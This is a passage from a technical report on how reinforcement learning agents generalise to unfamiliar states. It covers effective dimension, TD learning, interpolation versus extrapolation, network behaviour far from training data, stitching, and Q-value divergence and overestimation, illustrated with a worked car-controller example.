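A learner that used this distance would generalise only where it should, but computing it requires knowing the rewards and transitions of both states. Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, notes that the standard method takes a lot of computation and needs a table of states, which had kept it from being used on large problems. He trains an approximation that also works with continuous states. Such an approximation can give a distance for a state the learner has never visited, but only by predicting how the state will behave from how it looks, and that prediction is based on the states the learner already knows. For a new green hallway, the estimate would be good if colour had never mattered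 before and still doesn't.

Two states can have the same value even when actions have different consequences in each. Both might be worth 5, for example, when one calls for braking and the other for steering. A representation that keeps only the information needed to predict value may merge them, while one that predicts the rewards after each action would keep them apart. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that the two kinds of representation can generalise very differently, and that a reward-predicting one can speed up learning when the learner moves to a new task.

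### When a set of features generalises

Suppose the learner has fixed a set of *k* features and estimates value as a weighted sum of them. In *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2022) use a single number, the *effective dimension*, to measure how much a return observed in one state reveals about the other states.

Suppose the learner has one sampled return from every state and fits its weights by least squares. Each state's estimate is then a combination of all the returns, including its own. The effective dimension is the largest share that a state's own return has in its estimate, multiplied by the number of states. In an environment with 400 states, a table has an effective dimension of 400, because each estimate comes entirely from its own state's return. A single feature with the same value everywhere has an effective dimension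 of 1, because every estimate is the average of all 400 returns. For other sets of *k* features, the effective dimension is between *k* and 400.

Le Lan and colleagues prove an error bound in which the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the representation's effective dimension. A representation can have a low effective dimension and still be poor. A constant feature, for example, generalises perfectly from one state to all the others but gives the wrong value in almost every state. The bound therefore also includes the error that would remain with unlimited data.

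A small change in an environment can significantly affect how well a learner estimates value. One experiment compared a 20 by 20 grid with a *torus*, a grid whose opposite edges join up, so that walking off the right side leads back in at the left. The features came from the *successor representation*, which describes each state by how often the policy is expected to visit every other state from there. On the torus, the effective dimension stayed close to the number of features, which is the best possible result. On the ordinary grid, it rose well above the number of features when there were many, and value estimates from 300 sampled states were significantly worse than on the torus.

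Le Lan and colleagues also measured five neural-network learners on 60 Atari games, using each network's last hidden layer as its features. Learners with a lower effective dimension tended to score higher, and the order of the five by effective dimension matched their order by score. Because this is only a correlation, they then trained one learner on fixed records from 17 games with an added penalty designed to lower the effective dimension. Its average returns rose significantly. But the penalty also prevented a separate problem, in which the features collapse into fewer independent ones, so they say it is hard to tell which effect was responsible.

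The theorem is of limited use here because it assumes that the learner's targets are actual returns and that the training and testing states are drawn uniformly from the same environment. It can therefore explain why experience of some states in a maze is informative about the rest of that maze, but it does not cover a different maze.

### How learning from estimates can weaken generalisation

Q-learning is a *temporal-difference* (TD) method, which means its targets include the learner's own estimates instead of complete returns. Lyle and colleagues argue that this affects which parts of the value function a learner learns first, which in turn affects how well it generalises.

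Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and every estimate is too low by 10. Each target includes the next state's estimate multiplied by γ, so the target is too low by 9 and differs from the current estimate's error by only 1. Now suppose the errors alternate, so that each state whose estimate is 10 too low leads to one whose estimate is 10 too high. The target is then too high by 9, and the difference is 19. The learner therefore corrects alternating errors much faster than uniform errors of the same size.

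Lyle and colleagues derive the general rule for a table. They split the error into components according to how much each varies between a state and its successors. A component with eigenvalue λ, where 1 means constant and −1 means alternating at each step, shrinks in time *t* by the factor

$$e^{-t(1-\gamma\lambda)}.$$

With γ = 0.9, 90% of a constant error remains after one unit of time, but only 15% of an alternating error does. Training on actual returns would leave 37% of each.

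Smooth components hold over wide regions, so they would be the most useful in new states. Early in TD learning, however, a neural network has to fit targets that jump from one state to the next. To do this, it has to learn to change its estimate for one state without changing its estimates for neighbouring states, and the analysis suggests that this tendency persists.

To test this, they took a set of transitions, trained on each one separately and recorded in a matrix how the estimates for the whole set changed. In a table, each update changes only one entry, so the matrix has the highest possible rank. If updates spread widely, its rank is low. On Atari games with frequent rewards, networks trained by Q-learning had a higher rank after training than before, and came to resemble tables. Networks trained without rewards, whose targets contain no such jumps, kept a low rank. Across 16 games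 with computer-generated levels, networks that learned a policy directly generally had a lower rank early in training than those that learned values.

Another experiment, by Lyle and colleagues, bears directly on the second premise. They trained a new network to copy a trained program's choices, using only transitions that the program had collected. In several of the games, the copy did significantly better than the original on levels that neither had seen, although in others it made little difference. Training with steady targets from the start was enough to change what the copy did in new situations, even though it had no additional experience of the game.

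### Does training favour good generalisation?

Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard reinforcement learning textbook, argued in a 2025 interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, that nothing in the training procedure pushes networks towards good generalisation. "Gradient descent will not make you generalize well," he said. It finds a solution to the problems in the training data, but if some solutions generalise well and others badly, he sees nothing in the algorithm that makes it more likely to find the good ones. Where networks do generalise well, he credits the researchers, who try different representations until one of them transfers. As evidence, he cites networks' tendency to lose old skills when they train on something new, which is a case of updates spreading where they do harm.

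Gradient descent can tend toward some solutions over others that fit the records equally well, even though Sutton is right that the loss measures only the fit. This happens even in the tile-coding controller. Some settings of its weights that match both braking records exactly give braking at 30 a value of 100, and others give −100. Of all the settings that match, gradient descent from zero weights always reaches the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which gives 7. Researchers call such a tendency the *implicit bias* of training. It could explain why networks with far more weights than examples can fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data, which Guo and colleagues describe as a puzzle for classical theory.

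But an implicit bias helps only to the extent that it suits the problem. If braking at 30 returned 2, the preference for small weights would be a handicap. Lyle and colleagues mention evidence that neural networks favour simple functions, and that this makes value estimates less accurate where the true values change abruptly, as they do at the thin wall. Sutton's claim therefore holds in a narrower form. Gradient descent does choose between solutions, but nothing in the algorithm checks whether the choice suits the problem. People make that check when they test several architectures on new data and keep the one that works.

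Training on broad data can also give a learner a useful measure of similarity without a researcher designing it by hand. A network's kernel changes as it learns, so a network trained on a wide range of material starts its next task with a kernel shaped by that material. In the interview, Patel supported this point with the example of language models, which once struggled with basic arithmetic and now solve olympiad problems. Sutton replied that nobody knows what such models saw in training, and that a problem with only one solution does not test how well a learner generalises, because there is no bad alternative to avoid. Patel then turned to programming, where many designs meet the same specification and models have become better at choosing ones that developers like. Sutton again credited the people who adjust the systems until they generalise well.

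His objection is fair as a point about method, since success on a problem is weak evidence of generalisation if the training data are unknown. But if broad data do shape which situations a network treats as similar, the first premise of the argument needs amending, because the learner's evidence is no longer limited to its own actions and rewards. A car controller built on a network already trained on footage of other drivers might treat a speed of 120 as similar to 40 in some respects, such as the view ahead, and different in others, such as stopping distance. It could not have learned that from its own four records. Whether it would then choose correctly between braking and steering would depend on what the footage showed about obstacles at high speed.

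## Interpolation, extrapolation and the edge of the data

So far, this report has mostly used "interpolation" to mean estimating a value from records on either side of it, as with the car at 30. Researchers use the word in at least four senses, and the same state can count as interpolation in one sense and extrapolation in another.

### Four meanings of "interpolation"

In learning theory, a model interpolates when it fits its training data exactly. A straight line through the two braking returns does this, and so does the tile-coding controller after enough training. This sense of the word describes only the fit to old cases. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, warn against confusing it with the geometric sense, which concerns where a new case lies relative to the old ones.

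In the geometric sense, a new point counts as interpolation if it lies in the *convex hull* of the data, which means that it is a weighted average of recorded points:

$$x = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1.$$

The hull of two speeds is the range between them, and the hull of three points on a map is the triangle they form. Each point in a hull is a weighted average of recorded states, with weights that are nonnegative and sum to one. An averager's weights can meet the same conditions, but it uses them to combine recorded values. No such weighted average of 20 and 40 equals 120, so the car at 120 is extrapolation in this sense even for an averager.

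*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes three kinds of good performance by which policies, if any, can reach the states where it occurs. Performance is good when the learner's value estimates are close to the returns it goes on to earn, and those returns are close to the best possible. *Repetition* is good performance in states that the trained learner regularly meets when it follows its own policy. *Interpolation* is good performance in states that some other policy could reach but this one does not. *Extrapolation* is good performance in states that no policy can reach from the usual starting point, although the rules of the environment still apply there.

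An evaluator can apply these definitions without seeing the training records. But during training the learner may have visited states that its final policy avoids. Witty and colleagues point out that a learner using a table could therefore pass the test for interpolation without generalising, because it had already explored every state.

The remaining sense concerns settings that stay fixed during an episode, such as the grip of the road. If training used grip values from 0.3 to 0.9, testing at 0.5 is interpolation and testing at 0.1 is extrapolation. Researchers use this sense when they test a trained policy under changed physics.

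These senses can differ widely when the data has a gap in the middle. Suppose a simulator trains the car in towns, where obstacles appear at every whole speed from 10 to 20, and on motorways, where they appear at every whole speed from 100 to 120. The controller then meets one obstacle at 50 and another at 121.

| Sense of "interpolation" | Speed of 50 | Speed of 121 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fit to the records | No verdict | No verdict |
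| Inside the convex hull | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
| Reachable by another policy | Depends on the simulator | Depends on the simulator |
| Inside the range of settings | Interpolation, if speed is a setting | Extrapolation, if speed is a setting |

If reachability is the criterion, whether 50 counts as interpolation depends on why there are no records at that speed. It is interpolation if the car could have met an obstacle at 50 but its policy kept it on other roads, and extrapolation if the simulator never places an obstacle where the car could meet it at that speed. The controller makes the same estimate in both cases because the records are the same.

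Judging risk by the hull ranks these speeds in the wrong order. The speed of 121 lies outside the hull but is only 1 away from a record, while 50 lies inside it but is 30 away from the nearest record. Between 20 and 100, the better action could switch between braking and steering several times, and the data would not show it. None of the four senses accounts for the distance to the nearest record.

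### The car at 120

A speed of 120 is outside the hull of the original four records and far from all of them. At a speed of 20, braking returned 10 and steering returned 2, while at 40, braking returned 4 and steering returned 5. A nearest-neighbour method uses the returns at 40 as its estimates for 120.

A straight line continues the trend instead. The return for braking falls by 0.3 for each unit of speed, and the return for steering rises by 0.15. Over the 80 units from 40 to 120, this gives

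$$Q(120, \text{brake}) = 4 - 0.3 \times 80 = -20, \qquad Q(120, \text{steer}) = 5 + 0.15 \times 80 = 17.$$

The estimate of 17 is impossible because no return in this task exceeds 10. The line for steering passes that maximum at a speed of about 73. The task has no stated minimum, so −20 may be right if a crash at the speed being evaluated is penalized heavily enough. A designer who knows the maximum can cap the estimate for steering at 10, but the controller will still steer. Without such a correction, impossibly high estimates are especially harmful because a learner that picks the action with the highest estimate will act on them.

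The choice of scale also matters far more at 120 than it did at 30, where squaring the speeds moved the estimates by no more than half a point. Here it moves them by 40 and 20 points:

| Method | Braking at 120 | Steering at 120 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest record | 4 | 5 | Steer |
| Straight line in speed | −20 | 17 | Steer |
| Straight line in squared speed | −60 | 37 | Steer |
| Average weighted by inverse squared distance | 6.3 | 3.8 | Brake |
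| Tile coding with tiles 40 wide | 0 | 0 | Tie |

Three of the five methods steer, but as at 30, agreement between methods that use the same four records isn't evidence.

### How far a value network can be trusted

Real value networks have far more data than the car controller. *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) studies how the shape of that data affects them in *offline reinforcement learning*, where the program learns from fixed records and can't try actions itself.

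Their simplest test was a walk along a line from −10 to 10, with steps of up to 1 in either direction. The reward depended on the new position, rising smoothly from 0 at the left end to 0.75 in the middle and 1 at the right end. They trained value networks on several sets of 200 steps, each covering different combinations of position and step, and compared the learned values with the true ones. The pattern of errors varied between training runs, but errors consistently tended to be low inside the hull of the data and just beyond its edge, and higher further out. They concluded that value networks "interpolate well but struggle to extrapolate". However, the walk favours interpolation because nothing in it changes abruptly.

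Li and colleagues also proved a theorem. Let *x* be a new state–action pair, *x*<sub>near</sub> the nearest recorded one and *d* the distance between them. For an infinitely wide two-layer network, the learned value, written with a hat, satisfies

$$\bigl|\hat Q(x) - \hat Q(x_{\text{near}})\bigr| \;\le\; C\Bigl(\sqrt{\min(\lVert x\rVert, \lVert x_{\text{near}}\rVert)\; d} \;+\; 2d\Bigr),$$

where ‖*x*‖ is the distance of *x* from zero and *C* is a constant that depends on the training data. The closer a point is to the data, the less its learned value can differ from the learned value at the nearest record.

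The theorem's bound depends on the distance *d*, and the same formula applies inside and outside the hull. Being inside only guarantees that *d* is no larger than the greatest distance between two records. In the example with towns and motorways, that distance is 110, which is too large to be reassuring. If speed is the only input and *C* is 1, the bound is about 84 for the speed of 50, which is inside the hull, and about 13 for the speed of 121, which is outside it.

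More importantly, the theorem compares one learned value with another and does not mention the true value. To reach a conclusion about accuracy, one has to add two more terms:

$$\bigl|\hat Q(x) - Q(x)\bigr| \le \bigl|\hat Q(x) - \hat Q(x_{\text{near}})\bigr| + \bigl|\hat Q(x_{\text{near}}) - Q(x_{\text{near}})\bigr| + \bigl|Q(x_{\text{near}}) - Q(x)\bigr|.$$

The theorem limits the first term on the right, and a good fit to the data keeps the second small. The last term is the change in the *true* value between the record and the new point, which no property of the network can limit. At the thin wall, *d* is tiny but the true value changes greatly, so the network's smoothness causes the error. The theorem therefore guarantees accuracy near the data only if the true value is also smooth.

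Li and colleagues checked the theorem on records from three simulated walking and running robots. They created new points by mixing recorded ones, some inside the hull and some outside. The farther a new point was from the nearest recorded one, the more the learned values at the two points differed. These differences stayed within a tighter limit for interpolated points than for most extrapolated ones. The experiment supports the theorem but doesn't measure accuracy, because it also compared learned values with each other.

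### Two gaps in a maze

Li and colleagues ran a harder test in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must walk through a maze to a goal. They removed the records from two small regions on the way to the goal, about a tenth of the data. Both gaps lie close to recorded paths on the map. The kernel method in the earlier section could combine two trips because they met at a common point, but here no remaining trip crosses the gaps, so the program must choose actions inside them without recorded examples.

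Li and colleagues compared existing offline methods with their own, DOGE. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) pushes down the values of unrecorded actions, and implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns values only from recorded ones. DOGE allows unrecorded actions if they are close enough to the data. It draws random actions and trains a second network to predict how far each is from the actions recorded in similar states. It then trains the policy to maximize estimated value while keeping the average predicted distance below a limit, set to a typical distance for the recorded actions themselves.

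The table shows normalised scores before and after the removal, for two datasets in each maze:

| Maze | CQL | IQL | DOGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, first dataset | 65.2 → 10.7 | 70.4 → 10.2 | 80.6 → 33.2 |
| Medium, second dataset | 54.0 → 8.5 | 74.6 → 7.6 | 77.6 → 40.2 |
| Large, first dataset | 18.8 → 0 | 43.5 → 1.0 | 48.2 → 22.4 |
| Large, second dataset | 31.6 → 0 | 45.6 → 5.2 | 36.4 → 14.6 |

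CQL and IQL lost between 84% and 100% of their scores. DOGE lost between 48% and 60%, so Li and colleagues' statement that it "maintains competitive performance" is true only in comparison with the other methods. DOGE's results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 27.3 around a mean of 33.2 on the first medium dataset. Removing only one of the two regions reduced DOGE's total score over the four datasets by 41%.

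So some generalisation across a gap is possible, and a method that forbids unrecorded actions or penalises them everywhere loses that benefit. But an agent can still fail at a position between recorded ones, even in a maze where the remaining 90% of the data show how to walk and where the goal is.

### One filled line in Amidar

Witty and colleagues found that a much smaller change could make a trained agent fail. In the Atari game Amidar, the player moves along a grid of lines, earns a reward for each line segment it crosses for the first time, and must avoid five enemies. The researchers built a copy of the game with an editable board and trained a then state-of-the-art version of DQN on it until it played well.

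They then filled in a single segment before the game began. No policy could produce this state, because the board always starts empty. If anything, the change makes the game slightly easier, since the player has one fewer segment to cover. In the example they show, the program earned about a tenth of its usual reward.

The program did worst in wider tests with up to four filled segments or a new starting position for the player. It often stood still and sometimes lost without crossing a single segment. The changed boards were not too hard in themselves, since programs that Witty and colleagues trained on them from the start earned 77% of the original program's normal reward with filled segments and 90% with new starting positions.

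They also tested states that the program could have reached but normally didn't, by having people or other programs play the first part of the game, or by playing a burst of random moves first. Games from these states generally lasted longer than games from unreachable ones, and the program's value estimates were less wrong. The program overestimated its prospects in both kinds of state, whereas its errors in ordinary play were small and roughly balanced around zero.

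By the definition of a novel situation used so far, the board with one filled segment is hardly novel, because the program's experience is similar to it in almost every respect that decides the best move. The network's measure of similarity failed: changing a few pixels moved a familiar position far from all its training data. Witty and colleagues compared the activity of the network's last hidden layer in new and old states, and found that the states where it played worst were also the furthest from its training data.

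More varied experience helped, even though it did not include the changed boards. A program that began each training game with 50 random moves earned almost twice as much reward as the original in all the unreachable conditions. Random moves cannot fill in a segment in advance, but they lead the program to many combinations of filled lines and player positions that its own policy would never produce. Training for longer slightly reduced generalisation, although it raised the score in the ordinary game.

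### The hull in high dimensions

Amidar's screens have thousands of pixels, and in so many dimensions almost every new point lies outside the convex hull of the data.

Suppose there are 99 records, and a new one comes from the same source. On any single measurement, the new record has a 2% chance of being the highest or lowest of the 100, so it has a 98% chance of lying between two old ones. With 100 independent measurements, the chance of lying between old records on all of them is 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 13%. With 1,000 measurements, it is about 2 in a billion. These are the chances of landing in the box that encloses the data. The hull is smaller than the box, so the chances of landing in the hull are lower still.

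Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that, for points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull if there are far fewer than about 2<sup>d/2</sup>/*d* records. That threshold is about 11 trillion records in 100 dimensions, and it has more than a thousand digits for the 7,056 pixels of a shrunken Atari screen. An appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already concluded that generalising from such data requires extrapolation, even when the new cases come from the same source as the old. Balestriero and colleagues also argue that being inside the hull can't be what makes a network succeed, since image classifiers do well on new images and nearly all new images lie outside it.

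Balestriero and colleagues also drew the hull in a network's learned representation instead of in pixels, anticipating the objection that it belongs there. They used a network already trained on a large collection of photographs, which represents each image as 512 numbers, and chose some of those numbers at random. With 10 numbers, at least 90% of test images fell inside the hull of the training images on all three datasets. With 30, the share fell to 14% for handwritten digits, 0% for small photographs and 1% for larger ones.

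Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, argues that they still drew the hull in the wrong space. Two artificial neurons might respond to a single quantity, each most strongly at a different level. As the quantity rises, the pair of responses traces a curve. A value halfway between two recorded values is an interpolation, but its point on the curve isn't on the straight line between their points, so it falls outside their hull. The network's 512 numbers may likewise lie on a curved surface that only a few underlying quantities determine.

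To find those quantities, Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network to compress the 128 numbers in a classifier's last hidden layer into 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and then reconstruct the original 128. With eight numbers, and sometimes with four, the classifier worked as well from the reconstruction as it had from the originals. In that compressed space, nearly all the test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

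Compression can create this result artificially. Balestriero and colleagues applied several popular dimensionality-reduction methods to the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the hull of the others. In the resulting two-dimensional pictures, many corners appeared to be surrounded by others. Bonnasse-Gahot's check on the classifier's accuracy partly answers this concern, because it shows that the compressed numbers keep what the classifier needs. But it doesn't show that the classifier succeeds because the points lie inside the hull.

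In his next test, Bonnasse-Gahot compressed each image to 16 numbers, which left about half of the test images outside the hull, and compared the two groups. Distance to the nearest training image predicted whether the classifier would be right, and hull membership added little reliable information. The classifier tended to do well on images outside the hull but close to the data, and worse on those inside but far from it. The two sides therefore agree on more than their titles suggest. Balestriero and colleagues end by asking for a better geometric definition than the hull, and distance in a suitable representation is a reasonable candidate. Bonnasse-Gahot's evidence comes from classifiers of digits and small photographs, but the distances that Witty and colleagues measured in Amidar suggest a similar pattern for a reinforcement learner.

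*Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes* (Charniak, 2020) shows how much extrapolation depends on the way the input is represented. The program had to walk to a goal in a small walled room, and every test put the goal on a square that had never held it in training, so none of the test states could have been reached in training. When the input was a fixed map of the room, a program that learned a policy directly reached the goal in 18% to 28% of tests, depending on the number of training rooms. When Charniak redrew the map so that the program was always at the centre, success rose to 35% with one training room and about 90% with eight or more. What the program learns about a wall on its left applies to only one square on a fixed map, but to every square with a wall on the left on a centred map. Building in the symmetry of the room as well raised success to between 89% and 100%.

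No extra experience was necessary, but Charniak supplied the centred map himself. A learned representation may also treat different states as the same, the opposite of the failure in Amidar. The car controller can't tell a wet road from a dry one, so any measure of distance based on its input would classify the wet road as perfectly familiar.

### What networks do far from their data

Neural networks don't behave arbitrarily on inputs far from their training data, but two lines of research differ on whether their outputs keep growing in a straight line or return to a constant.

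The straight lines come from the most common type of artificial neuron, the ReLU, which outputs 0 if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. As the state moves outward from zero in a fixed direction, each neuron in the first layer eventually either stays off or stays on. Once no neuron in the network switches, the output is a sum of straight lines, which is itself a straight line. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that this happens soon after the input leaves the training range. They proved how quickly the output approaches a straight line for very wide two-layer networks. In experiments with networks of various sizes, a straight line explained over 99% of the variation in the outputs outside the training data.

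Such a network can extrapolate correctly if the true function is also linear and the training data cover every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when one input had stayed constant in training, as road grip would for a car that had only driven on dry roads. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, square roots and cosines beyond the training range.

If the value of braking depends on the square of the speed, a ReLU network that receives the speed will get the value wrong at 120, however much data it has from lower speeds, while one that receives the squared speed may get it right. Xu and colleagues drew this lesson more generally. Networks that work on graphs can find shortest paths in graphs larger than any they trained on if their design already includes taking a minimum, because they then have to learn only addition. As with Charniak's centred map, people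 who understood the task supplied the part that made extrapolation work.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern in networks that process images and text. As the inputs became less like the training data, through added noise, rotation or a change from photographs to sketches, the predictions moved towards a single value. This value was usually close to the *optimal constant solution*, the best prediction a network could make if it had to ignore its input. For a network trained on squared error, this is the average of the training targets. The pattern held across eight datasets, but not for inputs designed to fool the network.

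They traced this to the network's later layers. Training shapes each layer's weights to respond to the patterns that familiar inputs produce. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns less well, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then depends mainly on the *biases*, which are constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. These add up to roughly the optimal constant.

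For the car at 120, the two accounts lead to opposite actions. Continuing the straight lines gives −20 for braking and 17 for steering, so the controller steers. Reverting to the average of the records gives 7 for braking and 3.5 for steering, so it brakes.

The accounts don't contradict each other, because they concern different ways of being far from the data. Xu and colleagues let the input grow without limit, as when a speed rises to three times its highest recorded value. Kang and colleagues test inputs that have unfamiliar patterns but familiar sizes, and their theory assumes inputs no larger than 1. A car controller that uses speedometer readings is closer to the first case, and one that uses only camera images is closer to the second.

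Reversion to a constant can be useful, because a designer can influence the constant. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible label of an image. The reward was 1 for the right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common labels, always giving the same one earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, so declining is the best choice for a network that has no information about the image. Networks that reverted to these averages therefore tended to decline when an image was unfamiliar. The car controller would also default to braking, but only because braking happened to have the higher average at 20 and 40.

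Reversion to an average might also explain some of the overestimates in Amidar. If the network returned something like its usual value for a changed board and the agent then stood still, the estimate would be far above the reward the agent earned. Witty and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Kang and colleagues' findings also may not carry over, because they studied networks that learned from fixed targets, while a value network's targets include its own estimates.

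## Estimates built on estimates, and actions never tried

Q-learning and many other methods use *bootstrapping*, which means they use the learner's own estimates in their targets instead of waiting for complete returns. Bootstrapping let the kernel method value a route that the robot had never taken from end to end, and it makes values more than interpolated rewards. But it can also spread a wrong estimate for an untried action to states that the records cover well.

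### Routes nobody recorded

*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five states. Some recorded trips go from state 2 to state 3 but never on to state 4, and others go from state 3 to state 4. Recording more trips of these two kinds will never produce one that goes from state 2 to state 4, but bootstrapping can join the two pieces.

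This ability to join pieces of different trips is called *stitching*. The combined route is new, but the records contain every step of it.

Some popular methods, such as Decision Transformer and RvS, avoid bootstrapping and treat the problem as imitation. For each recorded state, they train a policy to repeat the recorded action when the goal is a state that came later in the same trip. Because the goal always comes from the same trip, "start at 2, go to 4" never occurs as a training example, so training doesn't guarantee the right action for it.

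Earlier work disagreed about whether such methods can stitch. Ghugare and colleagues found that a standard set of maze tasks couldn't settle the question, because most of the start and goal pairs used for testing already occurred together in the data. They collected new data in which each policy stayed in its own region of the maze, then tested the methods on starts in one region and goals in another. Decision Transformer and RvS both struggled. Giving Decision Transformer ten times as much data barely helped, and adding layers to it didn't help at all.

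A change to the training examples helped more. For each example, Ghugare and colleagues looked for a recorded state close to the goal, possibly from another trip, and replaced the goal with a later state from the trip containing that nearby state. An example that heads from 2 to 3 can then become one that heads from 2 to 4. This raised the success of both methods on five of six maze tasks. The change still depends on judging similarity, because it requires a measure of which states are close. Straight-line distance worked surprisingly well, even on images, but it would join trips from opposite sides of the thin wall.

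Bootstrapping also needs a measure of similarity, because real trips seldom pass through exactly the same state. An ant walking on a sheet of paper often crosses its own path, while a fly in a room hardly ever does. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) use this comparison in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* to ask whether stitching needs bootstrapping at all. Their programs learned online, each collecting 500 million transitions in a simple grid world where the task is to carry boxes to target squares.

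In one test, the program trained on moving boxes from one quarter of the board to an adjacent quarter, and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite one. With a single box, DQN, which bootstraps, was almost perfect. Two *Monte Carlo* methods, which learn from complete outcomes, did much worse than in training. But DQN's success rate fell as the number of boxes rose, reaching 0% with four. Often the program put one box in the goal quarter too early, which produced an arrangement that had never occurred in training.

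The other test used familiar arrangements. The program trained on boards where one of three boxes was already in place, then had to move all three. Most methods did well, including Monte Carlo ones that have no explicit mechanism for stitching. The exception was a Monte Carlo version of DQN, probably because it explored too little. Bortkiewicz and colleagues also found that enlarging the value network narrowed the gap between training and test performance more than switching to bootstrapping did.

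This result seems to conflict with the finding that extra layers didn't help Decision Transformer, but the experiments differed in two ways. Ghugare and colleagues enlarged a network that imitates actions from fixed records, while Bortkiewicz and colleagues enlarged value networks in programs that gathered their own data. Neither experiment shows which difference matters. The box experiments do show that stitching sometimes works without bootstrapping, and that bootstrapping isn't enough when the new route passes through unfamiliar states.

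### A value that grows without reward

Bootstrapping can also make estimates grow without limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) describes an example with two states and a single adjustable weight, *w*. The estimated value is *w* for the first state and 2*w* for the second. The first state leads to the second, and every reward is 0, so the correct weight is 0.

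Suppose the learner trains only on the step from the first state to the second. Its target is γ × 2*w*, its current estimate is *w*, and the update is

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(2\gamma w - w) = \bigl[\,1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)\,\bigr]\,w.$$

With γ at 0.99 and a step size α of 0.1, each update multiplies *w* by 1.098. A weight that starts at 1 reaches about 11,500 after 100 updates, though the learner has never received a reward. The weight keeps growing because each update that raises the first state's value towards the target also raises the target, which depends on the same weight, by almost twice as much.

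Three conditions jointly permit this, and in the example, removing any one of them stops the growth.

- **Function approximation.** In a table, the second state would have its own entry, which these updates would leave alone. The first state's value would approach 0.99 times that entry and stop. It might be wrong, but it would stay finite.
- **Bootstrapping.** If the learner used actual returns, the target would always be 0, and each update would multiply *w* by 0.9.
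- **Off-policy data.** Data are *off-policy* if they come from a different policy than the one whose values the learner is estimating. Here the learner never trains on the second state, although anyone who followed the policy would pass through it. When an episode ends there, the target is 0 and the estimate is 2*w*. An update on that step multiplies *w* by 0.6, which more than cancels the factor of 1.098.

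Sutton and Barto call this combination the "deadly triad". Averagers combine approximation with bootstrapping and still converge, so approximation alone doesn't cause the divergence. Murphy attributes it to bootstrapping methods typically not minimising a fixed objective, because their targets change as they learn. He notes that one of the simplest such methods converges if its formula is linear and its data come from the policy it is evaluating. That guarantee doesn't extend to every method, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points to an example of divergence with on-policy data.

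DQN meets all three conditions because it uses a neural network, bootstraps, and learns from a replay buffer filled by older versions of its policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents it as subject to the same danger. Yet DQN learned to play many Atari games, so van Hasselt and colleagues tested how often its values go wrong in practice. They trained DQN variants in 336 configurations on 57 games, three times each. Rewards were between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100.

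No run diverged without limit, but with plain Q-learning targets, estimates exceeded 100 in 61% of runs. Many rose above a million and then fell back to plausible levels. Runs with impossible values tended to score worse, though some played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000. An error that raises every action's value about equally doesn't change how the actions rank.

Impossible values were more common when the learner bootstrapped more. When Q-learning used one actual reward before its own estimate, 94% of runs exceeded 100, compared with 21% when it used ten. Replaying surprising transitions more often, which makes the data more off-policy, raised the share from 52% to 77%. With Q-learning, larger networks exceeded the limit more often, although they also scored better. Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected larger networks to be more stable because they might behave more like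 tables.

### The maximum and the impossible 17

Q-learning also tends to overestimate values, because its target uses the highest estimate among the available actions. Suppose braking and steering both have a true value of 5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 4 too high or 4 too low, independently of the other. The higher estimate is 9 in three cases out of four and 1 in the fourth, so it averages 7, even though each estimate on its own averages 5.

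The car controller that fits straight lines to its records has a much larger error to pick from. Suppose it now has some additional experience. On a slip road, which it can recognise, it can turn back, which has returned 8, or join a motorway. On 1,000 recorded trips it joined, received a reward of 0, met an obstacle at a speed of 120 and braked, for a return of −5. Its estimate for braking at 120 is therefore accurate. But it has never steered at that speed, and the line through its old steering records still gives the impossible value of 17. Its target for joining the motorway is

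$$0 + 0.9 \times \max(-5,\ 17) = 15.3.$$

All 1,000 records give this same target, so more of them would only reinforce the estimate of 15.3. The true value can't be above 9, and it is −4.5 if steering at 120 is worse than braking. One bad guess about an untried action has corrupted the estimate for an action the controller has taken 1,000 times. The controller will now join the motorway instead of turning back, and steer when it meets the obstacle. Capping the guess at the known maximum of 10 doesn't change this decision, because 0.9 × 10 is 9, still more than 8.

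According to the argument's second premise, similar records determine the estimate for an untried case. With bootstrapping, the estimate for the untried case also affects the estimates for the recorded states. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2021) explains how this can become a loop in a neural network. An overestimate for the untried case raises the values of recorded states, and because the network is smooth, raising those values can increase the overestimate.

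### The same data, with and without the chance to act

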